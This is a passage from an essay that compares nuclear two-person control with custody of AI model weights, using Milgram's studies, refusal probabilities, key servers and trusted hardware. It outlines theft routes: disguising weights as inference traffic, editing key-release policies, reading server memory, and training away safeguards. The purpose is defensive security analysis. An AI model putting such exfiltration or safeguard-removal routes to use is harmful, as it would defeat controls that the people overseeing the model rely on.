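Vasili Arkhipov was a Soviet naval officer whom many people credit with preventing nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was hot, its batteries were low, and it was out of contact with Moscow.

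The dramatic part of the story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who told it decades later. By his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. He calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, then decided to surface. Popular versions turn this conversation into a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone said no.

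Other submarine commanders from the same mission questioned Orlov's account. In his 1997 recollections, Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. He did not claim to have vetoed a launch. The commanders also remembered their instructions about the torpedoes differently, so it is unclear whose consent Savitsky needed.

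Moscow had not ordered anyone to fire, so Arkhipov did not refuse an order from the top. If Orlov was right, Arkhipov helped stop the captain, Savitsky, from firing without orders, which is the kind of danger the two-person rule addresses. Arkhipov's position helped him, because he was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and held the same rank as Savitsky, who could not simply replace him with someone more willing to agree.

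### Milgram's experiments

In the early 1960s, Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary people would obey an instruction to hurt someone. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock whenever the man answered a question wrongly, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

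Milgram then had two more actors sit beside the volunteer and pose as fellow volunteers. One refused to continue after 150 volts, and the other after 210. This time only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end. If keyholders behave similarly, one person's refusal could make others much more likely to refuse.

In another variation, the volunteer did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Raj is in a similar position when he approves a request that Ines will carry out. He may feel less responsible than she does, and that would weaken any system that relies on approvers.

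Critics have raised serious doubts about the experiments. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and a 2020 reanalysis by Gina Perry and colleagues found that those who thought the shocks were real were more likely to disobey. Perry had also found recordings in which the experimenter departed from his script to press people to continue. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that many volunteers cooperated because they believed in the scientific purpose, not out of blind obedience. That explanation is still worrying for AI companies, whose employees often believe strongly in the company's mission.

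Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. He stopped at 150 volts to spare the volunteers distress, and found that 28 of 40 were willing to go on, compared with 33 of 40 at the same point in Milgram's work. When the volunteers first saw one other person refuse, 19 of 30 were still willing. The drop from 70 to 63 per cent could easily be due to chance. This is a reason not to expect a single objection from Ines to change Raj's mind, but it does not refute Milgram's result, because Burger used one refuser instead of two and ended much earlier.

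Neither experiment reproduces a keyholder's situation. The volunteers could see or hear a man apparently in pain, whereas Ines and Raj would see a file transfer. The volunteers also didn't risk losing their jobs by refusing.

### How many refusals it takes

The effect of a refusal depends on how many people must agree. Suppose each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an improper order. If two people must agree, there is a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one refuses and blocks the order.

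If any two of three can approve, blocking the order takes at least two refusals, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

In a Minuteman squadron's 2-of-5 scheme, at least four of the five crews must withhold their votes to block a prompt launch. If each two-person crew withholds its vote 19 per cent of the time, the chance of that is 0.19⁵ + 5 × 0.81 × 0.19⁴, or about 0.55 per cent. The table shows the results for other chances of refusal, all illustrative.

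| Chance that each person refuses | Both of two must agree | Any two of three | Any two of five two-person crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% blocked | 2.8% blocked | 0.55% blocked |
| 30% | 51% blocked | 22% blocked | 20% blocked |
| 50% | 75% blocked | 50% blocked | 63% blocked |

Spare keyholders keep the system working when someone is ill or dead, but they also let a leader bypass anyone who objects. A squadron of ten conscientious but usually obedient officers is less likely to block a bad order than a single officer whose consent is essential and who would refuse 10 per cent of the time.

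Refusals may not be independent, however. If all the keyholders always made the same choice, every system in the first row would block the order 10 per cent of the time. That would be worse for the required pair but much better for the other two. Correlation can therefore help when keyholders need to refuse together, although it is dangerous when the threat is a conspiracy of rogue insiders.

Suppose the three keyholders in the two-of-three system decide in turn, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, which rises to 50 per cent if anyone before them has refused. If the first person refuses, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the other two will also refuse. If the first agrees and the second refuses, there is a 50 per cent chance that the third will refuse. The total chance of blocking the order is 12 per cent (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5), more than four times the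 earlier figure.

A refusal can spread among keyholders only if they know what the others have decided. Separating them makes it harder for a rogue keyholder to recruit a partner, but also for an honest refusal to spread. A company could get some of both benefits by keeping keyholders apart in their ordinary work and telling all of them at once when anyone refuses.

### When the leader can replace people who refuse

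These figures all assume that the leader accepts the first answer, but a leader who can dismiss keyholders can keep replacing them until someone agrees, like the president with his defence secretaries in the earlier illustration. If each candidate refuses with probability *p*, the leader will face an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) refusals before finding someone willing, or twice as many if two keyholders are required.

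If each replacement takes three days, a pair delays the order by an average of 16 hours when *p* is 0.1, six days when it is 0.5, and 54 days when it is 0.9. In every case, the pair has no chance of blocking the order permanently, as long as the leader has enough candidates and nobody stops him.

A delay can still help if someone uses it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) records its chairman, Bob Corker, saying that nobody can revoke a nuclear launch order once the president has given it and the military has verified it. A delay of hours before that point might let the cabinet or Congress intervene. In the hearing transcript at *The President and the Bomb* (2017), Feaver argues that the best reforms would give people as much time as possible to deliberate. At an AI company, a few days could be enough for the board to learn of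 Daniel's request and forbid the transfer.

Ines could lose her job over that delay, since most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and she might also lose shares worth more than her salary. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but making a backup is not illegal on its face. Even if she won a lawsuit, the judgment would come long after someone else had copied the weights.

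Refusing is in some respects easier for her than for a soldier. She cannot be court-martialed, she can resign at any time, and an experienced AI engineer can usually find another job. But if she resigned without telling anyone why, the effect would be the same as if Daniel had dismissed her.

Keyholders whom the leader cannot remove avoid this problem. If a company uses employees instead, it can make replacement slow and visible. For example, it could bar a new keyholder from approving anything for 30 days and notify every director whenever a keyholder leaves. These rules work only if Daniel cannot waive them. When *p* is 0.5, Daniel would expect to meet two refusers, and replacing them one after the other would mean waiting about 60 days.

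It also requires directors who are willing to act and able to make their decision last. OpenAI's board acted but could not make its decision last. Four of the six directors voted to remove Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. By 22 November Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four were leaving the board.

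The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost control of the outcome because the staff they needed to run the company sided with him. A law firm's later review found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The dispute did not involve a refused order or the custody of weights.

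## Can weights be held the way warheads are?

A keyholder's refusal protects the weights only if nobody can get them another way. If Ines refuses to send Daniel his copy but a colleague can reach a readable copy on a server, Daniel can ask the colleague. A custodian who refuses to hand over a warhead does not have this problem, because there is no second copy of the warhead.

### What copying and constant use change

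A stolen warhead is gone from storage, so anyone who counts the warheads will notice. At Minot nobody counted for 36 hours, but a count at any point would have revealed the loss. A thief can steal model weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so a company can check every copy on its list without learning that another one exists.

Stealing a model's weights also gives a thief more than stealing one warhead from a stockpile, because a single copy contains the whole model and can be copied again. If a company runs 5,000 copies and each independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing at least one that year is about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰). With 50 copies it would be 0.05 per cent.

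Companies keep many copies of a model's weights because customers use the model at all hours, and RAND points out that this limits how far a company can isolate the weights. Building a model also takes many teams, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that this leaves many people with access to the weights.

Constant use also makes theft harder to spot. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the answers the service must send. Suppose 100,000 customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at 32 bits per token. The service sends out 160 million bits a second, enough to carry a one-terabyte model in 14 hours. A thief who could disguise weights as answers would have ample traffic to hide them in.

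### What a split key can enforce

Encryption protects weights best while they are in storage. If unlocking the file takes any two of three keyholders, a thief who copies it without their help cannot use it, because no computer could try every possible key of the length that modern encryption uses. In this respect encrypted weights are safer than a warhead, whose lock may only delay a thief.

However, a server needs the weights in readable form to run the model, because it multiplies them by each customer's input. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for large models. Once Ana and Ben have unlocked the weights for service, they can't take back their consent, and whoever runs the server can use the model any number of times, for any purpose. Consent to launch a missile is also irrevocable,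 but it covers only that missile, which can be fired only once.

The company could ask its keyholders for new consent whenever a server starts. If each of its 5,000 copies of the model restarts once a week, the keyholders would receive about 714 requests a day, too many for anyone to examine. Companies therefore use an automated key server, which releases the decryption key to any machine that meets a written policy.

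The policy then matters more than the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights and edits the policy to give himself access. An administrator acting on Daniel's orders could make the same edit without breaking in. Keyholders should therefore have to approve changes to the policy, which are rare enough to read. The paper also recommends logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server disconnected until someone needs it.

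### How secure hardware narrows the gap

A policy is useful only if the key server can tell an approved machine from any other. Many processors now offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. The key server compares the fingerprint with its approved list. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form only that environment can open. The program decrypts the weights inside and sends out only answers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes this arrangement and says the machine's operator can run the service but cannot read the model.

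This lets keyholders control some of what happens after they unlock the weights. They can approve a program that answers questions but has no function for copying the weights out, and the key server will withhold the key from any other program. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes work on a small "loader" that handles the decrypted weights and runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The company was also exploring key servers run by other parties. If outside trustees ran the only key server, Daniel's staff could not start a copy on a new machine without them. Anthropic called the work early research and did not commit to a design.

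The UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic have tried joint control on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that they tested a model inside a secure environment set up by OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The environment was designed to keep the institute's biology questions hidden from Anthropic and the model's weights hidden from the institute. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which is small, old and public, and the questions were public too, so a failure of the protection would have exposed no secrets.

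Physical attacks are the largest known weakness. Anthropic's 2025 design relied on its computing providers to guard the buildings and the software that divides each machine among users. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of their isolation, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. They also warn that someone might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak the weights.

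*AI Security Priorities* concludes that existing trusted environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all computation with them internally and offer almost no other functions. The complete device is probably several years away, and the paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing the tamper resistance. Even this device would not stop a rival from training a new model to imitate the stored model's answers.

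RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that a government or company could build data centres today that protect finished models from the most advanced states, using proven technology such as one-way data links. RAND recommends these special-purpose sites for national security and emergency response. An ordinary AI company would probably struggle to run its research and commercial service in them.

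Weights could also become more like a physical object. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes permanently burning them into a chip's transistors. Guards could count those chips, but the company could not retrain the model on them and would still have to protect the file it used to make the chips.

A different approach is to make sure that nobody ever holds all the weights. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs one part of the model, and the parts keep changing in ways that leave the overall output the same. For example, suppose one participant multiplies the input by 2 and another multiplies the result by 3, which multiplies the input by 6 overall. An hour later they switch to 4 and 1.5, which still gives 6. A thief who copies the 2 in the first hour and the 1.5 in the second gets 3 instead of 6. Every participant has to take part in every answer,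 so each can withdraw consent at any time, but one absence can halt the service. A participant might also learn enough to build an equivalent model.

### Who makes the lock

Sandia, which developed the first permissive action links (PALs), worked for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, not the armed forces. The locks sit deep inside the weapon, so a unit would have to take the weapon apart to remove one. An independent maker prevents the user from redesigning the lock, but Blair's story of the eight zeros suggests that this is not enough if the user sets the codes.

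An AI company usually writes its own access software and employs the people who administer it. Daniel could tell them to change the policy or the program. Publishing the program's source code would not fully solve this, because whoever builds the program from it can add a hidden function. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that anyone can repeat exactly. The trustees' engineers could then build the program themselves and check that theirs is identical to the company's. They would also have to trust the chip maker, whose hardware signs the fingerprints.

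A PAL can be in place before a military unit receives the weapon, but the company usually has readable weights throughout training. A lock added later is useless if someone has kept an earlier copy. The company could destroy every readable copy once it has encrypted the model, but the trustees would have to trust the company's claim that none was left. Training inside a trusted environment would be more convincing, because the company would never hold readable weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention both options but leave the design of such training to others.

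### The companies that own the servers

Most AI companies rent at least some of their computers, so their weights often sit in buildings someone else owns. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that weights are therefore no more secure than the cloud providers that host them. Anthropic had promised to protect its models against corporate espionage teams, and it ran those models in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Habryka argues that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, a competent team could get physical access to a server and read the weights from its memory.

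Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. He later pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said this change put the threat out of scope. He doubted that cloud providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft given AI's capabilities at the time.

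Habryka answered that "insiders" normally means a company's own employees, not the executives of another company. He guessed there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three providers would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

Habryka and Clinton argued mostly about what Anthropic had promised. They said less about what a provider could actually do. Habryka described no tested attack, and Clinton could not discuss particular partnerships. But Anthropic relies on providers for physical security, which supports Habryka's general point. A theft would put a provider's whole cloud business at risk, which is a strong deterrent but does not make theft impossible.

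Coded locks protected American nuclear weapons on allied bases from the host country. Weights on a cloud provider's servers are also held on someone else's property, but they are already unlocked so that the model can run. The provider can therefore bypass the keyholders until chips can protect the weights from whoever owns the hardware.

### The acts that most resemble a launch

Some of the rare acts suited to keyholder approval resemble steps in handling a nuclear weapon. Exporting a full copy of the weights is like taking a warhead out of storage. Training away a model's safeguards is more like removing a weapon's lock, and starting a version without safeguards is the closest to a launch.

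| Act | When keyholders consent | What they can verify | What the log records | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting a full copy | Once per transfer | Who owns the destination and which machines will get the key | Each drive, courier and key release | Small if planned |
| Training away safeguards | Once per project | The purpose and the training examples | Each run and the version it produces | Hours or days of research, repeated often |
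| Starting a version without safeguards | At each start, with a time limit | Which version, who will use it and whether monitoring is on | Each start, user and expiry | Usually a day or less of research |

Exporting weights is the step best suited to control by keyholders. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in a few "weight enclaves", each inside one building, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. At 250,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about a year to leak out, so anyone who wanted it sooner would have to carry a drive through a guarded door.

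This gives keyholders two chances to stop Daniel. They can refuse to let the drive leave, or they can withhold the key at the other end. The limit would be much too low for the busy customer service in the earlier illustration, but the draft is mainly for companies that use their best models for internal research. Another drawback, according to the draft, is that training one model across several sites might become impossible.

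Training away safeguards is much harder to control. *AI Security Priorities* notes that relatively few training examples can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact, so the run may look like ordinary research. Approving the training program does not help much, since the same program can strengthen or remove safeguards depending on the examples it receives. It is probably better to let researchers retrain models freely inside the enclave and keep each new version locked there until someone has tested it. If researchers produce 200 versions a week and want to use three elsewhere, the keyholders need to consider only those three.

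Starting a version without safeguards is easier to control, because the model cannot run until the loader receives a key. Anthropic has suggested that a future loader might require a signature before the model can answer, issued by a safety classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous content. Someone who switched the classifier off would get no answers unless the keyholders had allowed an exception. A company could make each exception expire after eight hours. The signature requirement would not catch a model whose built-in safeguards someone had trained away, which is another reason to test new versions.

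Delay matters most in an emergency. Under the US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety demands an immediate response. For example, researchers might need an unrestricted version of the model to work out how an attacker is misusing it. Keyholders on call could handle most such cases within an hour.

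### Which nuclear controls survive the change of object

Storing the material in few places and requiring two people to act together both apply well to weights. The draft standard allows only tested and signed programs to run in the enclaves, and it would require two people with the highest internal clearance to be present in the secure areas at all times. Requiring two approvals for an export works much like requiring two officers to open a safe.

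An inventory needs to count something other than the weights, such as the drives that hold encrypted copies, the machines that may receive a key and the keys the company has issued. If the key server has released keys to 5,001 machines and the company lists 5,000, someone has to explain the difference. This check would reveal a copy that Daniel's staff had unlocked through the key server, but not one that a thief had read from a server's memory.

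Tamper evidence carries over less completely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares enclosures that show when someone has opened them with enclosures that disable the chip. Enclosures that only show tampering are probably simpler to build, though the paper notes that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. A launch crew can notice a broken seal before anyone launches a missile, but by the time someone notices one on a server, the weights may already be gone. The most sensitive machines therefore need enclosures that disable the chip or erase the key.

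The controls that depend most on having a physical object to guard are counting the stock to prove nothing is missing and recovering what was stolen. Recovering a stolen warhead ends the danger from it, but police who seize a drive containing stolen weights still have to find out whether the thief made another copy, and they may never know.
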